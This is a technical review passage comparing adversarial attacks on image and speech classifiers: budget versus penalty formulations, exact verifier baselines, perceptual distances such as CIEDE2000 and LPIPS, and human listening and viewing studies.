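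Tjeng and colleagues counted how many MNIST test images had an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ budget, and for how many of those images PGD found one. The next table covers four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist perturbations up to a different ε with a method that also makes robustness easier to prove. For every image, the solver determined whether an adversarial example existed within the budget. The percentages are shares of the test set and leave out images that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

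| ε | Adversarial example exists | PGD finds one | Share missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 14.4% | 11.3% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 43% |

On a network with ordinary adversarial training, PGD missed 12% at ε = 0.1.

PGD failed most often when the true minimum was close to ε. In the one-pixel network, PGD with a random start and a budget below 0.5 succeeds only if it starts below s = −0.1, where the gradient points the right way. The chance of this is 37.5% at ε = 0.4, 33% at ε = 0.3 and 25% at ε = 0.2. Each run therefore becomes less likely to succeed as a search lowers ε towards the true minimum, so the search tends to stop too early and overestimate the smallest distance.

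PGD can also find an error without finding the worst one. *E-Globe* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, PGD's result was on average 0.204 above the lowest achievable value of the verification objective at ε = 0.03, while the paper's own slower search came within 0.003. That gap matters to a tester who wants the most damaging perturbation, but it is little help in estimating the size of the smallest one because it is measured in units of the network's scores.

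### UG100: both kinds of attack against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi compared both kinds of attack with exact ℓ∞ distances and released the results as a dataset called UG100. They trained 18 small networks with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used three architectures and trained a standard version of each, an adversarially trained version and a version designed to make exact solving easier. They attacked about 2,250 images per dataset and ran the exact solver, MIPVerify, for up to two hours per image in the main runs. The whole project took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

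The pool contained seven attacks. Three gradient attacks used a hard budget and a search over ε: PGD, the closely related basic iterative method (BIM) and the one-step fast gradient sign method. The Carlini-Wagner attack used a penalty. DeepFool and the boundary-following attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* fit neither group, and the seventh added random noise. The table shows how much each attack's distances exceeded the exact ones, averaged over the nine networks. It omits the random-noise attack, whose distances were on average at least five times the minimum. "Strong" settings favor accuracy over computing time, and "balanced" settings are faster.

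| Attack | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (budget) | 10.9% | 11.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| PGD (budget) | 11.0% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Fast gradient sign (budget) | 44.4% | 44.4% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner (penalty) | 17.5% | 22.6% | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 21.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Boundary-following | 18.5% | 18.7% | 508.7% | 50.6% |

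With both groups of settings, the iterative budget attacks came closest to the true smallest perturbation on MNIST, but the penalty attack beat them on CIFAR-10. DeepFool, the best single attack on CIFAR-10, was worse than all three on MNIST, except for a narrow lead over the penalty attack with balanced settings. These results do not favour either formulation in general. The two formulations also differ less here than their labels suggest, because the settings for the penalty attack, Carlini-Wagner, include the shrinking threshold of its ℓ∞ version, which works much like a falling budget.

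The attacks' settings also had a large effect. On CIFAR-10, the boundary-following attack did ten times worse with the strong settings than with the balanced ones. The strong settings gave it 5,000 steps instead of 200, but also a learning rate 100 times smaller, which probably caused the worse result. The penalty attack's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 17.4% to 10.7% with more steps, a smaller learning rate and a threshold that shrank by 1% at a time instead of 10%.

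Many of the gaps on CIFAR-10 were too small to matter in a stored image. With strong settings, PGD came within one brightness level (1/255) of the exact distance for 77% of the images, and the penalty attack did so for 90%. PGD's error was more predictable, however. A straight-line fit from its distances to the exact ones explained 95% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on MNIST, compared with 93% and 91% for the penalty attack. A tester with exact results for similar networks could therefore correct PGD's distances more reliably.

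Taking the closest result from all seven attacks reduced the average excess to 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty attack, it would have been 4.7% and 3.8%. Without PGD, it would have been 4.3% and 2.5%, but BIM, which finds similar perturbations, was still included. For all six architectures, the excess was larger on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one, with the widest gap on one MNIST architecture (8.8% against 4.5%). A reference curve built from many attacks, like the one in AttackBench, may therefore make adversarially trained networks look slightly more robust than they are.

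Marro and Lombardi excluded the images for which MIPVerify did not prove a minimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. For one standard CIFAR-10 network, they excluded 44%. If the attacks also do worse on these images, the true errors are larger than those in the table.

### Why the evidence stops at small networks

The solver's time depends more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues tested two digit-classification networks with 4,804 units each at ε = 0.1. The solver took 3.5 seconds per image on the network trained for provable robustness, which had 121 undecided units on average, and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one, which had 546. For the same reason, they could run the solver on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, and it reached its time limit for only 0.31% of images. That network misclassified 73% of unaltered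 test images, so it is a poor guide to how attacks behave on accurate models.

Newer verifiers still find the exact minimum only in limited cases. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used them to search for the exact ℓ∞ limit of each image, running several values of ε in parallel. They found that the method took too much computation to give dependable results for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs. In ℓ0 the minimum is a whole number of pixels, so it must be ε + 1 if a verifier proves that changing ε pixels is not enough and an attack finds an adversarial example that changes ε + 1. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports both the proof and the example for individual images, but its detailed comparisons with other verifiers stop at six pixels.

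For larger networks, testers can only find lower and upper bounds on the smallest perturbation. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), for example, compares certified lower bounds on the worst-case lead with PGD's upper bounds, and narrows but does not close the gap between them. Such gaps can be far too wide to rank attacks. Even on small digit networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified lower bound on the ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true minimum, while the iterative budget and penalty attacks in UG100 were on average within about 23% of it.

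The errors measured on small networks can't be used to correct results for large ones. In UG100, the strong attack pool's average excess over the true minimum ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% among networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters, depending on the data, architecture and training.

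## Perceptual distances for images

An exact solver finds the smallest perturbation in a given norm, but another perturbation may be harder to see. Researchers have therefore designed attacks that use distances closer to human perception. A penalty attack can use such a distance with almost no changes, because it needs only the distance's gradient. A budget attack also needs a projection, which has no simple formula for these distances.

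### Why norms match visibility poorly

A norm weights every pixel and colour channel equally, but people see changes in some more easily than in others. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, show this with a plain green patch whose red, green and blue values are 15, 240 and 15 on the 0-to-255 scale. They add random noise of up to 15 levels to the green channel, and then the same noise to the blue channel instead. The two perturbations are equal in every norm, but only the green-channel noise is visible.

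A perturbation's norm can also be large when the image looks almost unchanged. If an image consists of alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel inverts every pixel. The ℓ∞ distance is then 1, the largest possible, although the two images look nearly the same. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, name sensitivity to shifts and rotations as one of the main disadvantages of norms.

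### EAD and projected gradient descent

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used a penalty attack to argue that ℓ∞ alone is a poor measure of visibility. Their attack, EAD, minimises

c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²,

where g is the margin loss with a confidence κ. With β = 0 this is the Carlini-Wagner objective. The ℓ1 term keeps a pixel unchanged unless the weighted loss has a slope of more than β there, so the perturbation concentrates on the pixels that matter most. Sharma and Chen used β = 0.01, the largest value they tried and the most successful.

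They made adversarial digits using three undefended networks and tested them on the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. For projected gradient descent (PGD), they tried budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the smallest one that gave the highest success rate. Each cell gives the targeted result, then the untargeted one.

| Attack | Success | Mean ℓ1 | Mean ℓ2 | Mean ℓ∞ |
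|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% / 99.9% | 188.3 / 270.5 | 8.95 / 13.27 | 0.60 / 0.80 |
| CW, κ = 50 | 92.9% / 99.1% | 117.5 / 78.7 | 8.04 / 5.60 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% / 94.5% | 49.6 / 34.3 | 5.18 / 4.19 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% / 99.6% | 93.5 / 57.7 | 7.71 / 5.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

In the untargeted case, EAD with κ = 50 succeeded almost as often as PGD with less than half the ℓ2 distance and about a fifth of the ℓ1 distance. It did so by changing some pixels from black to white or back, which an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 forbids. PGD at ε = 0.8 changed the average pixel by about a third of the brightness range. (Any ε of 0.5 or more is enough to turn every digit into a uniform grey square.)

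Sharma and Chen conclude that EAD's changes are much less visible, but they judged this by inspecting the images themselves. Their side-by-side picture also favours EAD because it matches the two attacks on ℓ∞ distance. This pairs PGD at ε = 0.8 with EAD at κ = 10, a setting that fooled the defended network on only 39.9% of the digits. The choice of ε also puts PGD at a disadvantage, since a smaller budget might have given nearly the same success rate with a much smaller perturbation.

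The experiment is better evidence about the choice of norm than about penalties and budgets, because PGD ran only with ℓ∞ budgets. The two penalty attacks support this reading, since they differ only in the ℓ1 term and the optimiser but had very different success rates. In untargeted attacks at κ = 10, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the defended network on 4.9% of the digits, compared with 39.9% for EAD.

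### How CIEDE2000 measures colour

CIEDE2000 is an international standard formula for the difference between two colours. It first converts each pixel from red, green and blue values to lightness L, chroma C (the strength of the colour) and hue H. The difference is then

ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) ).

The factors S_L, S_C, S_H and R_T depend on the colours being compared, and their formulas come from large studies of human colour judgements. For example, S_C is 1 for a grey pixel and 5.5 for a pixel with a chroma of 100, so the same change in chroma counts much less in a strong colour than in a dull one.

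According to Rony and colleagues, people generally can't see a difference with a ΔE below 1, but they can see one between 1 and 2 on close inspection and one between 2 and 10 at a glance. On the green patch, lowering the green value by 15 levels gives a ΔE of about 3.4, while raising the blue value by 15 levels gives about 0.5. Both changes have the same norm, but their ΔE values agree with what the eye sees.

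Zhao and colleagues combine the pixel differences into one number for the whole image by taking their Euclidean norm. If every pixel in a 299-by-299 image changes by a ΔE of 1, the norm is 299.

*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses a simpler alternative to CIEDE2000, the ℓ2 distance in CIELAB, the colour space on which CIEDE2000 is based. A budget in this space is again a ball, so the constraint takes little extra computation. However, Zhao and colleagues consider this distance less faithful to human vision than CIEDE2000.

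### PerC-AL: alternating instead of weighting

Zhao and colleagues first put CIEDE2000 into the Carlini-Wagner objective in place of the squared ℓ2 distance, and searched for the weight c as before. Because this search was slow, they also designed PerC-AL, an attack with neither a weight nor a budget. Each step works as follows:

1. If the model is still correct, take a step of length α against the correct classification.
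2. If the model errs, take a step of length β′ that reduces the colour distance.
3. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to whole brightness levels.

The attack returns the successful image with the smallest colour distance. On the linear classifier used earlier, where the smallest perturbation is 0.25, suppose the step lengths are α = 0.1 and β′ = 0.04. The length of the perturbation is then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.26, 0.22, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24 in turn, and the smallest successful length is 0.26. The step lengths limit the precision, so PerC-AL reduces α from 1 to 0.01 during the run.

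The next table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, from Zhao, Liu and Larson's *Supplementary Material for “Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations”* (2020). Every attack had a 100% success rate. DDN is the attack with a changing ℓ2 budget. The ℓ∞ column is in brightness levels.

| Attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign, rising ε | 1.94 | 1.02 | 255.9 |
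| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.32 | 4.11 | 46.5 |
| CW, 9 × 1,000 | 0.41 | 3.74 | 54.2 |
| CW with CIEDE2000, 9 × 1,000 | 0.56 | 6.58 | 33.0 |
| PerC-AL, 100 steps | 0.53 | 5.58 | 30.4 |
| PerC-AL, 1,000 steps | 0.51 | 8.92 | 26.6 |

The iterative gradient sign method, which uses an ℓ∞ budget, changed pixels by only about one level but had by far the largest colour distance because it changed nearly all of them. PerC-AL made larger changes to individual pixels but had about a tenth of the colour distance. PerC-AL with 100 steps also did slightly better than the penalty version with up to 9,000 steps.

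These gaps may not be visible. Even a total of 255.9 corresponds to a root-mean-square ΔE of about 0.86 per pixel, below the threshold of 1, although single regions could exceed it. Zhao and colleagues say that colour distance may make little difference when perturbations are small, and they recommend it mainly for high-confidence adversarial examples, which need larger changes.

### The coding error and ALMA's colour results

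When Rony and colleagues compared PerC-AL with ALMA, their attack with a self-adjusting multiplier, they found that PerC-AL's code for CIEDE2000 returned wrong distances and gradients. They confirmed the errors using published test values for the formula. The colour distances in the table above probably come from the same code, so they are unreliable. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns don't depend on the formula.

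Rony and colleagues also built a penalty baseline by putting CIEDE2000 into the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table lists median colour distances, and the means are geometric. Every success rate is at least 99.8%.

| Network | CW, 9 × 1,000 | PerC-AL, 1,000 | ALMA, 100 | ALMA, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ | 2.12 | 5.82 | 3.65 | 2.08 |
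| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ2 | 1.63 | 4.83 | 1.94 | 1.58 |
| **CIFAR-10, mean** | 0.93 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ2 | 1.64 | 6.07 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ | 2.05 | 6.12 | 1.61 | 1.46 |
| **ImageNet, mean** | 1.39 | 3.42 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With 1,000 steps, ALMA had the smallest median distance on all six networks. Its median was only 2% to 3% below the penalty baseline's on the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but about a sixth of the baseline's on the undefended ImageNet network.

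PerC-AL came last on every network, although it beat the penalty version in Zhao and colleagues' own test. The wrong gradients are a likely reason. On three of the four adversarially trained networks, PerC-AL's median rose with 1,000 steps instead of 100, as expected if extra steps reduce the wrong quantity. The comparison therefore can't show whether alternating is worse than weighting, which would require running PerC-AL with the corrected formula.

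### How LPIPS compares two images

CIEDE2000 compares colours pixel by pixel, so it still treats the shifted columns as completely different from the original ones. LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from the two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Pass both images through a trained image classifier, usually AlexNet, and record the outputs of several layers.
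2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of channel values to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions.
4. Join all the values into one long vector φ for each image, and take the Euclidean distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Suppose a single layer has two positions and two channels. The original image gives (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the perturbed image gives (4, 3) and (2, 0). Scaling turns the original's values into (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and the perturbed image's values into (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The change at the second position disappears because the network's response became stronger without changing its pattern. The difference at the first position has length 0.283, and dividing by √2 gives an LPIPS distance of 0.2.

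Other papers use different versions of LPIPS. The original adds a weight for each channel, learned from human judgements. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that sums squared differences without taking the root. Without the root, the distance in the example would be 0.04 instead of 0.2, so a budget of 0.5 may allow different amounts of change in different papers.

### What projection costs

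An attack brings a perturbation back within an ℓ2 budget by multiplying it by one number. For LPIPS, the set of images within a budget depends on a whole network and is not convex, so Laidlaw and colleagues use two approximations.

Bisection searches along the straight line between the perturbed image and the original until the distance equals ε. With ten halvings this takes 11 forward passes. The result is within the budget, but a closer acceptable image may lie off the line. A version of Newton's method instead follows the gradient of the distance d:

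x′ ← x′ − (d − ε + s) · ∇d / ‖∇d‖²,

where s = 0.01 makes each step slightly too long so that the search ends sooner. It usually needs two or three steps, each with a forward and a backward pass.

Kireev and colleagues avoid the problem when training networks by perturbing each layer's outputs directly and giving each layer its own ℓ2 budget, so projection is again a multiplication. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, versus 9.4 hours for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that some real image produces these outputs, so the method doesn't give a tester an adversarial image.

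### PPGD and LPA

Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for the same problem, which is to find the highest loss within an LPIPS budget ε. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) enforces the budget by projection. At each step it treats both the loss and the network behind LPIPS as linear and solves

maximise ∇L · s subject to ‖Js‖₂ ≤ η,

where s is the step, η is its allowed LPIPS length and J is the matrix of slopes of φ with respect to the pixels. The best step points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L.

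Suppose a unit change in the first of two pixels moves φ by 2, a unit change in the second moves it by 0.5 in a perpendicular direction, and the loss rises by 1 per unit change in either pixel. The best direction is (0.25, 4), which puts nearly all of the change into the second pixel, where LPIPS is less sensitive. A step of LPIPS length η = 0.1 in this direction raises the loss by about 0.206, compared with 0.097 for a step of the same length along the ordinary gradient.

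For a real image the matrix is far too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the solution with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large linear systems. It then projects the image back into the budget.

The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) uses a penalty instead and maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. As in the example with three candidates, an attack using this kind of penalty can find a fixed-budget solution that one using a plain weighted sum misses. Here λ multiplies the distance, so it corresponds to 1/c in this report. LPA starts at λ = 0.01 and runs five rounds of gradient steps, multiplying λ by ten after any round that leaves the image outside the budget. If the final image is still outside, the attack projects it once.

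The two attacks need similar amounts of computation. Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPGD with 40 steps and LPA with 40 steps per round. With bisection and a separate AlexNet to measure the distance, PPGD then takes 800 forward passes and LPA takes 612. Adding up the individual operations gives about 280 backward passes for PPGD and 400 for LPA, for totals of roughly 1,080 and 1,010 passes. Their formulas give 800 and 412 backward passes instead, apparently because they count backward passes for bisection, which needs none.

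The next table shows how many images each network still classified correctly at ε = 0.5. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and "perceptual training" means adversarial training with a faster version of LPA.

| Network | Under PPGD | Under LPA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ2 | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, manifold regularisation | 8.7% | 9.1% |
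| CIFAR-10, perceptual training (AlexNet) | 26.6% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-100, trained for ℓ2 | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual training (AlexNet) | 31.1% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100, perceptual training (own network) | 29.2% | 2.4% |

LPA reduced accuracy more than PPGD on 16 of the study's 21 networks, tied on four and did worse on one, which used manifold regularisation (a defence that does not train on adversarial examples). LPA was also more successful at other budgets. Against perceptual training on ImageNet-100, it succeeded on 76.5%, 98.4% and 100% of images at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, compared with 47.9%, 68.6% and 91.8% for PPGD. However, viewers noticed LPA's changes more often at each of these budgets, so the two attacks were not equally visible at the same LPIPS budget.

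LPA's lead also depended on how the attack measured and enforced the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network with each combination of projection method and LPIPS network. The table gives the attacked network's accuracy in each case.

| Distance measured by | Projection | Under PPGD | Under LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ε = 0.5 | bisection | 45.2% | 4.2% |
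| AlexNet, ε = 0.5 | Newton | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| the attacked network, ε = 0.25 | bisection | 43.3% | 39.6% |
| the attacked network, ε = 0.25 | Newton | 49.7% | 53.8% |

When the distance was computed with AlexNet, changing the projection method shifted PPGD's result by 16.5 points and LPA's by less than two. This suggests that errors from repeated approximate projections weaken PPGD, whereas LPA projects at most once. When the distance was computed with the attacked network itself, LPA's advantage nearly disappeared with bisection and reversed with Newton's method. The penalty attack was stronger in the setting Laidlaw and colleagues recommend for evaluation, but not in every setting.

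### The smallest LPIPS distance

Rony and colleagues looked for the smallest LPIPS distance that causes an error. They compared ALMA with LPA, which they ran in a binary search over ε, and with a penalty baseline that uses LPIPS in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table lists median distances multiplied by 100, with geometric means.

| Network | CW, 9 × 1,000 | LPA with search | ALMA, 100 | ALMA, 1,000 |
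|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.32 | 4.81 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ | 0.50 | 5.06 | 6.76 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ2 | 0.64 | 6.42 | 7.66 | 1.82 |
| **CIFAR-10, mean** | 0.47 | 5.39 | 2.47 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 2.39 | 5.02 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ2 | 2.22 | 6.83 | 3.96 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ | 1.68 | 5.66 | 2.99 | 2.11 |
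| **ImageNet, mean** | 2.07 | 5.79 | 1.59 | 1.13 |

Rony and colleagues describe the penalty baseline as equal to or better than ALMA on both datasets, but its ImageNet mean was 2.07, compared with 1.13 for ALMA. The baseline had smaller medians on all four adversarially trained networks, while ALMA did better on both undefended ones. On the undefended ImageNet network, ALMA's median was only a tenth of the baseline's, which was enough to give ALMA the lower mean for the whole dataset.

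The penalty baseline's search seems to have failed on that undefended network. Its median distance was higher there than on the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, although an undefended network should be easier to fool. It also stopped after about 2,300 forward passes on average, compared with about 7,700 and 6,800 on the other two. On those two, the baseline found smaller distances than ALMA but used seven to eight times as many passes as ALMA's 1,000.

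LPA's medians were about 2 to 40 times those of ALMA with 1,000 steps. They also varied little, from 4.81 to 6.83, while ALMA's ranged from 0.12 to 2.90. LPA's distances therefore seem to depend more on the attack than on the networks. This may be because LPA starts by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 image this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 0.55, more than the 0.38 that ALMA typically needed to cause an error in its ℓ2 tests. The noise matters little at a budget of 0.5, but it could dominate at budgets near 0.01.

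LPA probably also took fewer steps here than the 200 in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. Its pass counts are consistent with about ten values of ε and 110 to 125 gradient steps for each. Even so, ALMA with 100 steps in total did better than LPA on four of the six networks. Rony and colleagues did not test PPGD, so these results don't show how an attack that projects at every step would do at such small distances.

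### When the distance itself can be fooled

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so small perturbations can fool it too. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value that maximized LPIPS. The distance rose above 0.5 on nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation images. They treat that level as visible, yet they describe the changes as nearly imperceptible. In a separate test, ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 lowered the agreement between LPIPS and human similarity judgements by up to 15 percentage points.

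The opposite error, a small LPIPS distance for a visible change, would help attackers more. An attack that minimises LPIPS searches for images with this error, whether it uses a penalty weight or a distance budget. A tester who compares two attacks by LPIPS alone may therefore favour the one that better exploits this error.

Ghazanfari and colleagues retrained LPIPS's weights on adversarial examples and repeated both attacks with the new distance, R-LPIPS. On the CIFAR-10 network with perceptual training through AlexNet, accuracy fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. LPA was the stronger attack under both distances. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that R-LPIPS makes the attacks stronger, but they used a budget of 0.5 for both distances. Since R-LPIPS gave much smaller values than LPIPS for the images in their first test, the same budget may simply have allowed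 larger changes.

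## Tests with human viewers and listeners

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed benefits from a smaller measured distance only if people notice the change less. Several research groups have checked this by showing people altered images or playing them altered speech. Most of these studies change the distance measure along with the formulation, so they can't separate the effects of the two. The main exception is Laidlaw and colleagues' viewing test of their two perceptual attacks.

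### Same or different?

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited viewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each viewer saw an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for one second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. Each pair was either a photograph and an adversarial version of it or, as a control, two identical images. Viewers called 4.1% of the identical pairs different.

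The study collected about 14,000 judgements, five for each of 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three budgets each. Laidlaw and colleagues do not give the number of viewers. The table shows how often viewers noticed a difference for four of the attacks, followed by each attack's success rate.

| Attack | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2, 4 and 8 over 255) | 7% / 30.4% | 11% / 44.3% | 39% / 55.7% |
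| ℓ2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% / 40.6% | 12% / 59.0% | 51% / 88.5% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% / 47.9% | 9% / 68.6% | 25% / 91.8% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% / 76.5% | 27% / 98.4% | 45% / 100% |

Within each attack, a larger budget always made the change more noticeable. At the customary ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, viewers saw a difference in 39% of pairs, so that budget is no guarantee of invisibility. (The success rates in different norms are not comparable, because each attack faced a network trained to resist it.)

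LPIPS computed with AlexNet was the best predictor of what people noticed. Its average for each attack and budget had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of viewers who saw a difference. A ResNet-50 did nearly as well, and even an untrained network did better than the ℓ2 distance. These correlations are based on averages over many images, so they don't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a single image.

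The last two rows compare projection (PPGD) with a penalty (LPA) under the same distance measure, LPIPS. LPA had higher success rates, but its changes were more visible. At the two smaller budgets, viewers noticed them two to three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD may leave part of its budget unused, or LPA may be better at finding visible changes that LPIPS underestimates.

LPA's lead mostly disappears when the attacks are compared at equal visibility. Linear interpolation between PPGD's three results gives a success rate of about 76% when viewers notice 14% of its changes, and LPA's success rate at that visibility was 76.5%. When viewers notice 25% of changes, interpolation gives about 95% for LPA, compared with 91.8% for PPGD. Three budgets per attack are too few for a precise comparison, but the penalty's large advantage at equal LPIPS seems to come mostly from more visible changes.

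### Speech with a falling loudness limit

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, altered recordings so that Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech speech recognition system transcribed sentences they had chosen. They measured the perturbation by its loudest sample, relative to the loudest sample of the speech, in decibels (dB). This is the ℓ∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the speech's peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

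The attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ) subject to loudness(δ) ≤ τ.

After each success, Carlini and Wagner's audio attack lowers the limit τ and continues from the latest perturbation, until it finds no further solution. It therefore combines the two approaches, using a weighted penalty within a shrinking budget. Carlini and Wagner added the limit because penalising the loudest sample directly makes the search oscillate, as penalising the ℓ∞ norm does on images.

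The attack produced the exact target sentence in every test, which paired 100 recordings with ten targets each. The mean distortion was −31 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation peak about 2.8% as high as the speech's.

A different loss lowered the mean to −38 dB, or about 1.3%. The original loss keeps falling as characters that are already correct become more certain, so the search keeps working on them. The new loss, like the margin loss, stops falling once a character is correct. It also gives each short stretch of sound its own weight, because a single weight large enough for the hardest character is too large for the easy ones. However, the quieter examples are guaranteed to work only against a simpler method of turning the network's output into text.

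Carlini and Wagner did not run a listening test. They assumed that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible, and they invited readers to listen to the examples.

### A penalty on audible sound

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) based their distance on hearing instead. A loud sound masks quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, making them inaudible. The researchers used the original recording to calculate a masking threshold for each frequency and moment, below which listeners should not hear the perturbation.

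Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 40, 25 and 10 dB. A perturbation with levels of 38, 20 and 5 dB should be inaudible. A listener may hear one with 20 dB at all three frequencies, because it exceeds the last threshold by 10 dB. A limit on overall loudness would still favour the second perturbation, because it has less total energy.

Their attack on Lingvo, a speech recognition system from Google, has two stages:

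1. It minimises the recognition loss within a hard ℓ∞ budget. Every ten steps, if the attack works, it cuts the budget to 80% of its current value, or of the perturbation's peak if that is lower.
2. It removes the budget and minimises the recognition loss plus α times the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold. It raises α by a fifth when a check finds that the attack works and lowers it by a fifth when a check finds that it fails.

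Here α multiplies the audibility term, so it corresponds to 1/c in this report. The penalty is zero below the threshold, which makes the threshold a soft budget for each frequency at each moment.

Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise the masking penalty without first limiting the size of the perturbation, because a large perturbation is hard to reduce below the masking threshold while still fooling the network. Their attack therefore starts with a budget search and uses the result as the starting point for a penalty search.

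### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners on Mechanical Turk and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each listener wore headphones and completed 20 tasks from one of three experiments. The recordings came from 100 randomly chosen examples. Carlini and Wagner's attack and the new attack used the same target sentences, and both always succeeded.

| Question | Loudness limit (Carlini and Wagner) | Masking penalty (Qin) | Reference |
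|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain noise? (yes) | 66% | 23% | 19% for clean speech |
| Which of two sounds more natural? (chose the clean one) | 82% | 66% | 50% by guessing |
| Are these two identical? (yes) | 24% | 76% | 85% for the same file twice |

The masking attack was much harder to hear in all three experiments. In the first experiment, its result was not statistically different from that for clean speech. But when listeners could compare it with the original, they picked the clean recording 66% of the time, so the changes were still somewhat audible.

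This experiment changed both the distance measure and the formulation, so the result cannot be attributed to either one alone. The earlier attack limits the loudest sample with a hard budget, and the later one penalises sound above the masking threshold with an adjustable weight. The later attack also runs for 4,000 extra steps in its second stage.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had listeners rate different settings of an attack based on a model of human hearing thresholds, and found that the model greatly improved the sound quality.

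A masking threshold can also be applied without a penalty. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) uses the threshold to gate the perturbation, with a fixed tolerance of 0 to 40 dB, and adds an ℓ2 budget with projection. A listening test that compared this kind of attack with one that uses a masking penalty, on the same recordings and system, would separate the effect of the threshold from that of the penalty.

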